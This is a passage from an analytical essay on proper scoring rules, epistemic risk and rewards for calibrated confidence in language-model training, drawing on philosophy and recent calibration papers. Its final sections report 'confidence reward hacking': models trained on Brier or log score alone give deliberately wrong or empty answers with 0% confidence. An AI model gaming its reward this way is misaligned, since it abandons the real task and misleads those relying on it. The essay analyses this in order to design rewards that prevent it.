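Horowitz holds that rational people must regard their own credences as the most accurate response to their evidence, a requirement known as immodesty. Only strictly proper rules meet this requirement. David Lewis illustrated a failure of immodesty with a consumer magazine that recommends one toaster but also recommends a rival magazine that prefers a different toaster, so nobody can follow all of its advice.

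Before the polls come out, the two voters have different strictly proper rules. Under any such rule, the recommended way to update is conditionalization, which means that on learning the poll results, each voter adopts the credence they previously had in a Democratic win given those results. The new credence therefore depends on the earlier credences and the evidence, not on the rule. If the voters swapped rules, neither would have a reason to change credence. So if they end up at 0.7 and 0.6, they must have started with different credences.

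The voters also cannot excuse each other as the diners can. The table shows the loss that someone with a credence of 0.7 should expect from adopting each of three credences. The cubic rule is the asymmetric one described earlier, with a loss of (1 − x)³ when the claim is true.

| Credence adopted | Brier | Log | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.220 | 0.632 | 0.142 |
| 0.7 | **0.210** | **0.611** | **0.137** |
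| 0.8 | 0.220 | 0.639 | 0.140 |

The first voter expects 0.6 to be less accurate than 0.7, whichever rule the other voter uses. So a difference in values doesn't explain why 0.6 would be right for someone else.

The table also shows where the rules differ. Sarah Moss imagines a scientist who will change your credence from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8 and lets you choose which. Judged from your current credence, the two options have the same expected Brier score, but 0.6 has the better expected log score and 0.8 has the better expected score under the cubic rule. Horowitz replies that neither choice is fully rational, and that ordinary disagreements do not restrict your options in this way. That seems right for ideal reasoners, but a trained model may be unable to produce exactly the right probability, and the choice among proper rules could then affect which wrong probability it learns to give.

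### What it would cost to let values move the credence

A measure that moves people away from their credences is improper. If errors count double under the Brier score, the best report at a credence of 0.7 is about 0.54, as shown earlier. In training, this rewards misreporting. It is even stranger as a person's own measure of accuracy, because the rule halves the odds each time it is applied. Someone who starts at 0.7 and adopts the recommended 0.54 will then prefer 0.37, and after that 0.23, without learning anything new.

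Absolute error has the opposite effect. Frank Arntzenius points out that an uncertain person following it would take a guess and stick with it, even if they knew they would learn more in an hour. Eric Swanson considers ways round this, such as waiting until all the evidence is in or undoing the distortion before each update. Horowitz compares the second remedy to keeping double books, because the person would need one set of credences for learning and another only to satisfy the scoring rule.

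One could instead keep the evidence and the values separate. Perhaps the polls support 0.65, and one voter raises this to 0.7 while the other lowers it to 0.6. Horowitz objects that this adjustment goes beyond the evidence, whereas the original idea was that values affect what the evidence supports. James might not have minded, since he was defending the right to believe on insufficient evidence. But anyone who accepts the adjustment must give up either immodesty or the usual rule for updating, and Horowitz thinks either would be a serious loss.

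Horowitz suggests that James's goals may be practical values that guide how much evidence to gather. They might also guide when to believe something outright, if belief is more like an action than credence is.

### Pettigrew's reply

In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2021) accepts that differences between strictly proper rules cannot justify different credences on the same evidence. Pettigrew replies that values can enter earlier, when a person chooses their priors, the credences they have before any evidence. That person cannot choose by maximising expected accuracy, because they don't yet have the probabilities needed to calculate it. *Taking risks and picking priors* (2020) calls someone in this position a "superbaby". Using the probabilities from the prior under consideration would not help, because every coherent prior has the highest expected accuracy when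 the expectation is calculated with that prior.

The superbaby therefore needs a decision rule that works without probabilities. *Jamesian epistemology formalised* uses the Hurwicz criterion, which puts weight h on the best outcome and 1 − h on the worst. A high h represents a truth-seeking attitude, and a low h an error-averse one.

Take a single claim that may be true or false, and let x be the credence in it. If x is at least 0.5, the best outcome is that the claim is true, with a Brier loss of (1 − x)². The worst is that it is false, with a loss of x². The weighted loss is

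h(1 − x)² + (1 − h)x² = (x − h)² + h(1 − h)

If h is above 0.5, this is lowest at x = h. If h is 0.5 or less, the lowest value in the permitted range is at x = 0.5. When x is below 0.5, the best and worst outcomes swap, so a credence of 1 − x always does exactly as well as x.

| Credence | h = 0.3 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.7 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **0.25** | **0.25** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.29 | **0.21** | 0.13 |
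| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.25 | **0.09** |

A cautious person starts at 0.5 and would still start there if they were more cautious. Someone with h = 0.7 starts at either 0.7 or 0.3, with no reason to prefer one to the other. Pettigrew proves that every strictly proper scoring rule gives the same result, provided the losses for the claim and its negation are added together. Attitude to risk can therefore change the starting probability, which Horowitz showed the choice of scoring rule could not do.

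When there are more possibilities, a person needs less boldness to favour one. In the earlier example of nine hypotheses, a person with h above 1/9 must choose a favourite, and at h = 0.7 the favourite gets 0.7 and the other eight get 0.0375 each. In a comment on *Jamesian epistemology formalised*, a reader objected that the rule makes people choose a hypothesis arbitrarily, and that this should disqualify it. Pettigrew answered that refusing to choose arbitrarily is also an attitude to risk, at the cautious end of a range, and that nobody has shown it to be the only rational one.

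The book replaces this rule with a more general one, partly because the original depends only on the best and worst outcomes. The new rule gives a separate weight to each outcome, ranked from best to worst. With three possibilities and weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the permitted priors assign those three numbers to the possibilities in any order. With two possibilities, the two rules are equivalent. If all weights are allowed, every coherent prior is rational for someone.

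### Whether the starting point keeps its influence

After choosing a prior, the person updates by conditionalization and takes no further account of risk. This is enough to reproduce the election example. Suppose the cautious voter starts at 0.5 and the bold one at 0.61, and both think the poll results are 1.5 times as likely if the Democrat is going to win. The cautious voter then moves to 0.6 and the bold one to 0.7.

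However, the bold voter could equally well have started at 0.39 and ended up at 0.49, below the cautious voter. Boldness in Pettigrew's sense means accepting a wider gap between the best and worst outcomes, and it does not favour the side the evidence later supports. The effect also shrinks as evidence accumulates. After ten more independent polls of the same strength, all three credences would round to 0.98 or 0.99.

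Horowitz asks why a person should use one decision rule at the start of life and a different one afterwards. Pettigrew answers that the prior already contains the person's attitude to risk, so using a risk-sensitive rule again would count that attitude twice. A second problem is that, with some weights, applying the Hurwicz rule again as evidence comes in produces a combination of prior and updating plan that another combination dominates.

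Wolfgang Schwarz objects to this in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, asking why only the attitudes someone had at the beginning should count. If a person grew more cautious in middle age, that change would give them no reason to revise their credences. One could let them choose a new prior at any time and then condition it on all their evidence, but Schwarz notes that a bold person could then jump between very different credences without learning anything. In the election example, the bold voter could go from 0.7 to 0.49 and back.

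Pettigrew calls such jumps irrational if the person still relies on the old credences to make decisions, but not if the person has abandoned them and started again. It is hard to see how an outside observer could tell these cases apart, and a user who asks a model the same question twice certainly could not.

### Cautious priors and learning

A more serious objection, which Pettigrew credits to Wayne Myrvold, is that cautious priors can prevent learning. An urn contains either one green ball and three purple ones, or three green and one purple. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, and draws again. The two kinds of urn and the colours of the two draws make eight possible combinations, and a cautious person gives each a credence of 1/8.

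The first ball is green, which should count in favour of the mostly green urn. But the person considers the four remaining possibilities equally likely, and two of them involve each urn, so their credence is still 0.5 that the urn is the mostly green one and 0.5 that the next ball will be green. If they had started with equal credence in the two urns and matched their other credences to the chances, these credences would now be 0.75 and 0.625 respectively.

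Under Pettigrew's rule, only a fairly bold person, who puts at least 9/16 of the weight on the two best outcomes, would choose that second prior. If the weights apply to the possible chances instead of the eight outcomes, a cautious person would choose the prior that allows learning. Pettigrew thinks either approach is permissible, and so accepts that someone who cannot learn from the first draw may still be rational.

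Schwarz thinks there is a more basic problem, because many questions involve no well-defined chances. If the first 17 birds on an island are green, one should expect the next to be green. A cautious person who considers every sequence of colours equally likely will not expect this. A bold person may, but may just as well adopt a prior on which 17 green birds make a blue one likely. Schwarz concludes that some possibilities deserve more credence than others from the start, whatever one's attitude to risk. In *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk*, Schwarz proposes starting with a range of probability measures that reflect this, instead of a single correct one.

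This objection seems decisive against treating a flat prior as the safe choice. The person at the urn avoided extreme credences, but also ignored evidence that would have made the next prediction more accurate. Horowitz adds that priors look like opinions about the world. Someone who expects early poll leads to last disagrees about elections with someone who expects them to fade, and calling this a difference in values explains little.

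### Babic's measure of risk

Boris Babic keeps risk in the scoring rule but uses it differently. *A Theory of Epistemic Risk* (Babic, 2019) measures how risky a set of credences is and relates this to a person's sensitivity to different kinds of error. A 2025 review by Babic, *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, which shares its title with Pettigrew's book, gives a simple case. A credence of 0.9 that a coin will land heads is very risky, because the Brier loss is 0.01 if it does and 0.81 if it doesn't. A credence of 0.5 is minimally risky, because the loss is 0.25 either way.

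Babic measures risk by integrating this spread, and shows that risk plus entropy is constant. Entropy here is the loss that people expect from their own credences. For the Brier score, and up to a choice of scale,

risk = (x − 0.5)² and entropy = x(1 − x), which sum to 0.25

An asymmetric rule can make a different credence the least risky. Under the cubic rule, the two losses are equal at about 0.42.

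Horowitz's argument does not undermine this account, because Babic does not use risk to tell anyone what to believe. A credence of 0.9 can be riskier than one of 0.6 and still be the one a person should keep if their evidence supports it. Babic also doubts that risk could guide belief, since people cannot choose their beliefs as they choose actions. This point has less force in training, where a designer chooses the reward, though not the resulting credences.

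### Put the caution in the decision

Horowitz, Pettigrew and Babic write about idealised people, and none of their works tests a language model. Extending their arguments to training requires inference, but simple arithmetic supports much of it.

Imagine that a designer takes Babic's measure and, as Babic does not propose, adds it to the Brier loss as a penalty:

(x − outcome)² + (x − 0.5)²

Expected loss is now lowest when the stated probability is halfway between the true probability and 0.5. In the running example of easy, medium and hard questions, a model that would have written 90%, 60% and 20% learns to write 70%, 55% and 35%. Three users each use an answer only when its stated probability is above their own threshold. The table gives their total scores over the 300 questions.

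| User's error penalty | Threshold | Score with honest probabilities | Score with cautious probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 30% | 129 | 114 |
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | 0 |

The most error-averse user now rejects every answer, including the easy ones worth having. The least error-averse user accepts the hard answers, which are right only 20% of the time, because the model has raised their probability to 35%. Moving probabilities towards 0.5 makes likely answers look less reliable and unlikely ones more reliable, and whether that is cautious depends on the user's decision. Users who knew the formula could reverse the change, but that would cancel the effect of the penalty.

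The alternative is to leave the probabilities at 90%, 60% and 20% and set a cautious threshold for showing answers. A deployer might show only answers above 75% by default. This also has a drawback, because the least error-averse user would score 86 instead of 129. But the probabilities remain accurate, so a user who can see them and change the threshold can recover the lost points.

Pettigrew's view of choosing for others supports the same conclusion. Two friends are roped together on a mountain in mist. They care equally about reaching the summit and avoiding injury, but one is much more willing to take risks. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for that friend, when leading, to press on for both of them. He extends this to credences, arguing that a person may rationally hold a belief that reflects an unusual willingness to take epistemic risks, yet do wrong by acting on it when the risk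 falls on others. A designer whose model serves many users is in a similar position. Pettigrew also suspects that a group should give extra weight to its more risk-averse members, which could justify a cautious default threshold.

This argument assumes that users apply a threshold sensibly. If they treat 90% as certainty, lower figures might lead them to better decisions, but only a study of users could show whether they do. The argument is also no reason to preserve overconfidence. A model that writes 75% on questions it gets right 60% of the time should write 60%, regardless of how much anyone values avoiding error.

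A closer counterpart to Pettigrew's superbaby is a topic where nobody has yet checked any of the model's answers. A designer who must supply a starting probability for that topic could reasonably choose 50% or 70%. If the starting figure counts as much as two checked answers and the model then gets 8 of 10 questions right, the estimates become 75% and 78%. After 800 right out of 1,000, both round to 80%, so checking more answers will usually help more than debating the starting point.

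## Choose among proper rules by weighting confidence thresholds

All strictly proper rules give the best expected score to the same report, but they differ in how heavily they penalize missing it, and real models will sometimes miss it. A small model may be unable to tell hard questions from medium ones, the training data may hardly cover a topic, or training may stop before the stated probabilities settle. The rule's penalties then influence which wrong probabilities the model states.

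A proper rule is, up to constants, a weighted total of the scores that users with different confidence thresholds would get by acting on the model's reports. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, credit an early form of this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and a more general one to Mark Schervish in 1989. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen used the same idea in 2005 to fit statistical classifiers to the thresholds that matter in a particular problem. A designer can therefore choose a rule by deciding how much each threshold should count. The rule can then reflect the designer's aversion to errors, while a model whose credence is 70% still scores best on average by reporting 70%.

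### From abstention to the Brier score

Suppose that, for a user with confidence threshold t, a right answer is worth 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. These are the earlier values of 1, −t/(1 − t) and 0 multiplied by 1 − t, so the user's best decisions stay the same. Using an answer that has probability p of being right is then worth p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t on average.

Now imagine many users, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, who all see the same answer with the same stated confidence c. Those with thresholds below c use the answer and the rest ignore it. Their average payoff is

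right answer: ∫₀ᶜ (1 − t) dt = c − c²/2

wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ t dt = −c²/2

At a confidence of 80%, a right answer earns 0.48 and a wrong one loses 0.32. Doubling both formulas gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the confidence. This equals 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. Damani and colleagues proposed this reward for training language models. A designer who adopts it gives equal weight to every confidence threshold from 0 to 1, even without intending to.

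Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general version. Their payoffs are 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. These are twice the payoffs above, plus 2t − 1 in every case, and an amount added in every case cannot change the best report. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, the rewards in the simpler units are

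right answer: ∫₀ᶜ (1 − t) w(t) dt

wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ t w(t) dt

The rule is strictly proper if every threshold has some weight. For a log-type rule, Wu, Liu and colleagues set w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), which is largest near 0 and 1. They wanted a model that performs well both for users who want a guess however likely it is to be wrong and for users who accept almost no errors. The total weight would be infinite, so they use only thresholds between ε and 1 − ε, where ε is small. Apart from a scaling factor, a right answer with confidence c then earns ln(c/ε) and a wrong one ln((1 − c)/(1 − ε)). With ε = 0.01 and their scaling, a right answer at 99% earns 1, a wrong one at 99% loses 1, and any answer at 1% earns nothing.

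### Why the unit of payoff matters

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, also spread the thresholds evenly but arrive at a different rule. They let a right answer pay 1 to every user, while a wrong one costs t/(1 − t). The averages become

right answer: c

wrong answer: c + ln(1 − c)

The result is the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS). In the earlier units, its weight is w(t) = 1/(1 − t), so a user with a 90% threshold counts ten times as much as one with a threshold near zero.

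Both rules are strictly proper, but they are based on different payoffs for right and wrong answers. If every user gains 1 point from a right answer, a user with a 90% confidence threshold must lose 9 points from a wrong one. Under the payoffs that lead to the Brier score, the same user gains 0.1 points from a right answer and loses 0.9 from a wrong one. Weighting all thresholds equally therefore has a definite meaning only once the designer specifies how much each user gains from a right answer.

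The weight in BAS grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a wrong answer at 100% would lose an infinite amount. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues prevent this by capping confidence at 99.99%, which makes the reward for such an error −8.2. More than half of that loss comes from thresholds above 99%, and few people who consult a language model are likely to require that much confidence.

When twelve models were evaluated with BAS, near-certain errors had a large effect on the results. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%), but their BAS was −2.97 and −1.26, respectively, because Llama 3.3 gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%. All twelve models scored below zero on this test, so users would have done better to ignore every answer.

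A correction after training removed most of the damage. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues used isotonic regression, which adjusts each stated confidence without reversing the order of any two answers. After they fitted it on 1,000 held-out questions, Llama's BAS rose to 0.024. Llama was right on about 19% of the questions, and giving every answer a confidence of 19% would have scored about 0.020. The correction therefore made the confidence safe to use, but not much more informative than a constant.

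Multiplying the BAS weights by 2t or 3t² puts more weight on high thresholds. This lowered GPT-4o's score on AIME from −5.1 to −9.5 and −13.6, respectively, but the order of the three models (DeepSeek-R1, then Grok-3, then GPT-4o) stayed the same on all three tests. The exact weights may matter little when the models differ this much.

### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose the true probability is p and the model reports c. Only users with thresholds between the two numbers make a different decision because of the mistake. Each of them loses the distance between t and p, so the total cost is

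cost = ∫ₚᶜ (t − p) w(t) dt

The table applies this to reports that are 20 percentage points too low or too high.

| Rule | Weight w(t) | True 70%, report 50% | True 70%, report 90% | True 30%, report 10% | True 30%, report 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Log | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 0.082 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.082 |
| BAS | 1/(1 − t) | 0.047 | 0.130 | 0.024 | 0.036 |

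Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because multiplying a whole rule by a constant changes nothing important. The log score penalizes overconfidence nearly twice as much as underconfidence when the true probability is 70%, but the reverse holds at 30%. It heavily penalizes reports that are too close to 0 or 1, whether they understate or overstate the probability. The BAS weight rises across the whole range of thresholds from 0 to 1, so overstating a probability is always penalized more than understating it by the same amount.

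The formula also explains why the log and cubic rules disagree in Sarah Moss's example, where the choice is between moving a credence of 0.7 to 0.6 and moving it to 0.8. The log rule's weight rises over that range, so 0.6 is better under that rule, while the cubic rule's weight, 3(1 − t), falls, so 0.8 is better.

A similar choice arises when a model can learn to write only two different confidence figures. In the running example of easy, medium and hard questions, it must give two of the three kinds the same figure. Under every strictly proper rule, the best shared figure is the average accuracy of the merged kinds, but the best pair to merge depends on the rule. The losses below are totals over one question of each kind, and the user scores cover all 300 questions.

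| | Merge easy and medium (75%, 75%, 20%) | Merge medium and hard (90%, 40%, 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Added Brier loss | **0.045** | 0.080 |
| Added log loss | **0.127** | 0.173 |
| Lost BAS | 0.096 | **0.068** |
| Score for a user with a 50% threshold | **100** | 80 |
| Score for a user with an 80% threshold | 0 | **50** |

Merging easy and hard questions is worse under all three rules. The Brier and log scores favour keeping the hard questions separate, which suits the user with the 50% threshold, while BAS favours keeping the easy ones separate, which suits the more cautious user. Both versions of the model are perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone gives a designer no reason to prefer either.

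### Training with two different weightings

Wu, Liu and colleagues tested their rewards by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They had first tried putting the threshold in the prompt, but it had little effect on the model's responses, so they had the model state its confidence instead. The table gives results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

| Reward | Algorithm | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC | Gain from thresholds |
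|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | PPO | 70.5% / 60.8% | 0.223 / 0.301 | 0.877 / 0.886 | 0.21 / 0.21 |
| Correctness minus Brier | PPO | 75.5% / 62.1% | 0.032 / 0.077 | 0.955 / 0.951 | 1.15 / 1.10 |
| Log-type | GRPO | 70.1% / 63.8% | 0.075 / 0.084 | 0.894 / 0.900 | 1.32 / 1.35 |

Adding the Brier term greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, and the comparison is fair because both runs used PPO. The comparison between the Brier and log-type rewards is much less clear because Wu, Liu and colleagues switched to GRPO for the log-type reward to make training more stable. Any differences could therefore come from the algorithm.

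The last column is the logarithm of how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when users apply thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. With those thresholds, the ratio equals the total confidence on right answers divided by the total confidence on wrong ones. A model can raise it by reporting 0% confidence on any question where its odds of being right are worse than the current ratio, even if the honest figure is 30%. The log-type reward's lead on this measure is therefore weak evidence that it produces better probabilities.

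Wu, Liu and colleagues also report proper scores on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems. The model trained with the Brier reward had a better Brier score than the model trained with the log-type reward, 0.161 against 0.179. It also had a better log loss, 0.527 against 0.722, even though the other model was trained with a log-type rule.

Some of the improvement carried over to SimpleQA, although the training used only mathematics. Brier training raised AUROC there from 0.56 to 0.70 and lowered smoothed ECE from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu, Liu and colleagues point out that this calibration error is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but it is still very large. The model got about 6% of the questions right and had a Brier score of 0.34, whereas stating 6% confidence in every answer would have scored about 0.05.

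They also trained the model to give a confidence for each step of a solution, using only the correctness of the final answer. To apply the Brier reward, they combined the step confidences into one number by taking either their product or their minimum. The product of ten steps at 80% is 11%, so a wrong solution can get a suitably low overall confidence even though every step has a fairly high one. The minimum avoids this because it is low only if at least one step has low confidence. On BeyondAIME, with GPT-5 judging the steps, training with the minimum gave an AUROC of 0.79 for individual steps, compared with 0.74 for the product and 0.62 before training.

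### From overconfident to underconfident rules

Tan and colleagues tested the effect of the weights more directly by building rules that differ only in how they weight confidence thresholds. An Overconfidence-k rule weights each threshold t in proportion to 1/(1 + kt), so low thresholds count most. An Underconfidence-k rule uses 1/(1 + k(1 − t)) instead, so high thresholds count most. With k = 4, the most heavily weighted thresholds count five times as much as the least heavily weighted. As k shrinks to zero, both families approach the Brier-based reward.

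As k grows, the Overconfidence rules approach plain correctness, putting almost all the weight on thresholds near zero, where users accept any answer. The Underconfidence rules approach BAS, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log Hybrid. They also prove that none of these rules rewards a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt.

Each rule is named for the error it penalizes less. Tan and colleagues define the miscalibration penalty as the expected reward lost by reporting c instead of p, which is the loss calculated above. A rule has an overconfidence bias if the penalty for reporting too high is always smaller than the penalty for reporting too low by the same amount, and an underconfidence bias if it is always larger. At a true probability of 70%, the penalty under Overconfidence-4 is 0.018 for reporting 90% and 0.024 for reporting 50%. Under Underconfidence-4, the penalties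 are 0.081 and 0.049. Honest reporting is still the unique best policy under both rules.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets: BigMath and DeepMath-103K (both mathematics), HotpotQA, and a version of HotpotQA with some of the source documents removed. They also trained Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K and the modified HotpotQA, and Gemma 4 E2B on the modified HotpotQA. They measure calibration bias as accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence. The table shows Qwen2.5's results on BigMath.

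| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration bias (points) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | −31.7 | 0.317 | 0.53 | 0.317 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 67.0% | −18.3 | 0.183 | 0.67 | 0.234 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 66.9% | −3.8 | 0.056 | 0.75 | 0.178 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 67.2% | −1.5 | 0.056 | 0.77 | 0.164 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 66.8% | −2.4 | **0.024** | 0.82 | 0.153 |
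| Underconfidence-1 | 66.7% | −1.9 | 0.031 | 0.83 | 0.153 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 67.7% | +4.2 | 0.044 | 0.83 | 0.150 |
| BAS | 66.8% | −0.5 | 0.047 | **0.85** | **0.143** |

Overconfidence declines down the table, as the theory predicts, but not at every step. Most of the change comes before Overconfidence-4. Below that row, the bias stays within about five points of zero, and some of the differences could be chance. Giving the higher thresholds a reasonable share of the weight seems to matter more than the exact shape of the curve. The BAS-trained model also had a better Brier score than the Brier-trained one, so the rule used to evaluate a model is not always the best one to train it with.

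Moving weight to the high thresholds, as Underconfidence-4 does, made the model safer on hard questions but less useful on easier ones, a trade-off that isn't visible in the averages. Tan and colleagues divided the questions into three groups according to how often another model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved them. The Brier-trained model was underconfident by 9 points on the easy group and 3 on the medium one. Since the groups are about equal in size and the overall bias was −2.4, it must have been overconfident by nearly 20 points on the hard group. A model that only partly recognises difficulty will behave this way even if it is well calibrated overall. With Underconfidence-4, the model was underconfident by 12 points on the easy group and 11 on the medium one, but overconfident by only about 10 on the hard one.

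The other models and datasets showed a similar trend, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K. Tan and colleagues attribute the exception to the many responses that broke the required format, which affected accuracy and therefore calibration. They also sampled only two responses per question in that test, compared with 16 in the others. All three models are small, and a larger model that judges difficulty better should depend less on the weights.

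Weighting high thresholds can also reduce accuracy. On DeepMath-103K, Qwen2.5 was 13 to 20 points less accurate with BAS than with the correctness reward, depending on difficulty. One possible reason is that a model that is usually wrong gains less from BAS when it learns to answer correctly. The gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at confidence c is the total weight on thresholds below c. At 20% confidence, this gap is 0.22 under BAS, 0.40 under the Brier-based reward and 1 under plain correctness.

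### Setting the weights

To choose weights, a designer needs an estimate of who will use the answers and what is at stake for them.

1. Divide the expected questions into groups by use. For each group, estimate R, the gain from a right answer compared with an abstention, and W, the loss from a wrong one, in the same units for every group. The group's threshold is W/(R + W).

2. Multiply each group's share of the questions by R + W to get its weight. This follows from the payoffs, because R and −W are R + W times as large as 1 − t and −t. It also settles the question of units that separates BAS from the Brier score.

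The support agent in the earlier example gained 12 minutes from a right answer and lost 28 from a wrong one, compared with saying "I don't know". Suppose the same model also helps people draft text and correct bills.

| Use | Share of questions | R | W | Threshold | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 30% | 6 | 4 | 40% | 8% |
| Support | 60% | 12 | 28 | 70% | 62% |
| Billing | 10% | 12 | 108 | 90% | 31% |

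Billing accounts for a tenth of the questions but nearly a third of the weight, because so much depends on each answer.

3. Spread each group's weight over a band around its threshold, since the estimates are rough, and spread perhaps a fifth of the total evenly from 0 to 1.

The evenly spread weight matters because all reports within an unweighted range of thresholds earn the same score. If the weight fell only on 40%, 70% and 90%, a model that was 71% sure could report 89% without lowering its score. This wouldn't hurt the three groups, but a new user with an 80% threshold would be acting on a number that training had done nothing to make accurate. At reported confidences below 40%, right and wrong answers would both earn zero, so the model would gain nothing from a small improvement on questions it usually gets wrong.

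4. Calculate what the model's known mistakes would cost. Suppose the model writes 75% on both easy and medium questions, where the true figures are 90% and 60%. Under the Brier score the two mistakes cost the same. With a fifth of the weight spread evenly and the rest exactly on the three thresholds, the mistake on medium questions costs about 23 times as much, because it leads support agents to use answers they should ignore. If the costs under the chosen weights are close to those under the Brier score, the simpler rule will do.

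5. Train one version with the chosen weights and another with the Brier-based reward, then score both on held-out questions using the chosen weights. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the version trained on the target rule will not always win. If the two are close, the Brier-based reward is the safer choice, because it depends less on guesses about who the users will be.

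## Reward correct answers without paying for deliberate mistakes

Under a proper scoring rule, the best confidence to report for a given answer is the honest probability that it is right. But a language model in training also chooses the answer, and a rule can be proper without favoring correct answers. If the model answers an arithmetic problem with "Napoleon" and states a confidence of 0%, its Brier loss is zero, the lowest possible. With honest confidence, an answer that has probability p of being right has an expected loss of p(1 − p). In the running example, this is 0.09 on easy questions, 0.24 on medium ones and 0.16 on hard ones, so the nonsense answer has a lower expected loss than the model's best effort on all three.

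Tan and colleagues use the term "confidence reward hacking" for a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with low confidence because that earns more reward than an honest attempt. "Deliberately" here means only that training has made the model likely to write answers that it gives almost no chance of being right, which can happen without a plan.

Damani and colleagues took a model that RLVR had brought to 63% accuracy on HotpotQA and continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward. Accuracy and ECE both fell to zero because the model now gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets, using either the Brier score or the log score as the only reward. In both cases, accuracy was at most 0.03% on every group of questions.

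The incentive to make deliberate mistakes does not arise when someone else chooses the claim that the model rates. In forecasting, for example, the model can't swap the question for an easier one. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that training on proper scoring rules alone lowered both the Brier score and the expected calibration error on 965 held-out questions. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a model to give a probability to each of several options supplied by the caller. Their loss adds the log score to the Brier score and covers every option, so the model doesn't pick a single answer that it could get wrong on purpose. The model reached 72% accuracy on about 10,000 decisions.

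### Beliefs that affect their own accuracy

The accuracy argument for coherent credences assumed that a credence doesn't affect whether the claim is true. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* examines what happens without that assumption. In one example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do one. A credence of c then has an expected Brier loss of c(1 − c), the same expression as for the model. The loss is 0.25 at c = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. If you choose your credence to minimize this loss, you should be certain of success or certain of failure. Yet the teacher's information supports neither outcome over the other, and if your credence in success conditional on that information was 0.5 before you heard it, conditionalization requires a credence of 0.5 afterwards.

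The standard calculation agrees with conditionalization only because it ignores the effect of a credence on the outcome. It holds the chance at 0.5 while comparing credences, so it gives certainty an expected loss of 0.5. Carr calls this quantity nonconsequentialist expected accuracy. If the calculation includes what a credence causes, no accuracy measure is proper in cases like this.

Michael Caie and Hilary Greaves, both in 2013, preferred to count the consequences of holding a credence. In Carr's second example, modelled on Caie's, this favours incoherent credences. You will do the handstand if and only if your credence in success is 0.5 or less. The most accurate pair of credences is 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, with a total Brier loss of 0.25, while every coherent pair loses at least 0.5. Caie concludes that rational people should sometimes have incoherent credences. Carr concludes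 instead that rational belief should fit the evidence and does not aim at accuracy in the ordinary sense, which means the dominance argument needs some other justification.

Whichever view is right about people, reinforcement learning counts consequences by design. It makes a response more likely when that response receives more reward, whether the extra reward came from a better probability or a worse answer. The parallel isn't exact, because your credence changes a fact about the handstand, while the model only replaces one claim with another that is easier to assign a probability to. A designer can hold the answer fixed while scoring the confidence, which brings back the nonconsequentialist calculation, or reward correctness as well, so that the response with the best consequences is also the one the designer wants.

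### Correctness minus the Brier score

Damani and colleagues chose to pay for correctness. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward that the previous section derived from evenly weighted thresholds:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0 and q is the stated confidence. The expected Brier loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

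p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the best response is the answer most likely to be right, given with honest confidence. In the running example, the expected rewards are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.04. A deliberate error with 0% confidence gets a reward of 0, so an honest attempt always has a higher expected reward, though only slightly higher on hard questions.

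The guarantee only compares honest reports. If the model is overconfident, its expected reward is q(2p − q), which is negative whenever q is more than twice p. A model that writes 50% on the hard questions earns −0.05 on average, less than it would get for nonsense. Writing 20% would earn more than either, so honest reporting is still the best strategy, but early in training the model may learn to write nonsense first.

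To see which other proper rules would work, let λ be the reward for a correct answer, and let s(1, p) and s(0, p) be the rule's losses for a right and a wrong answer at confidence p. With honest confidence, the expected reward changes with p at the rate

λ − [s(1, p) − s(0, p)]

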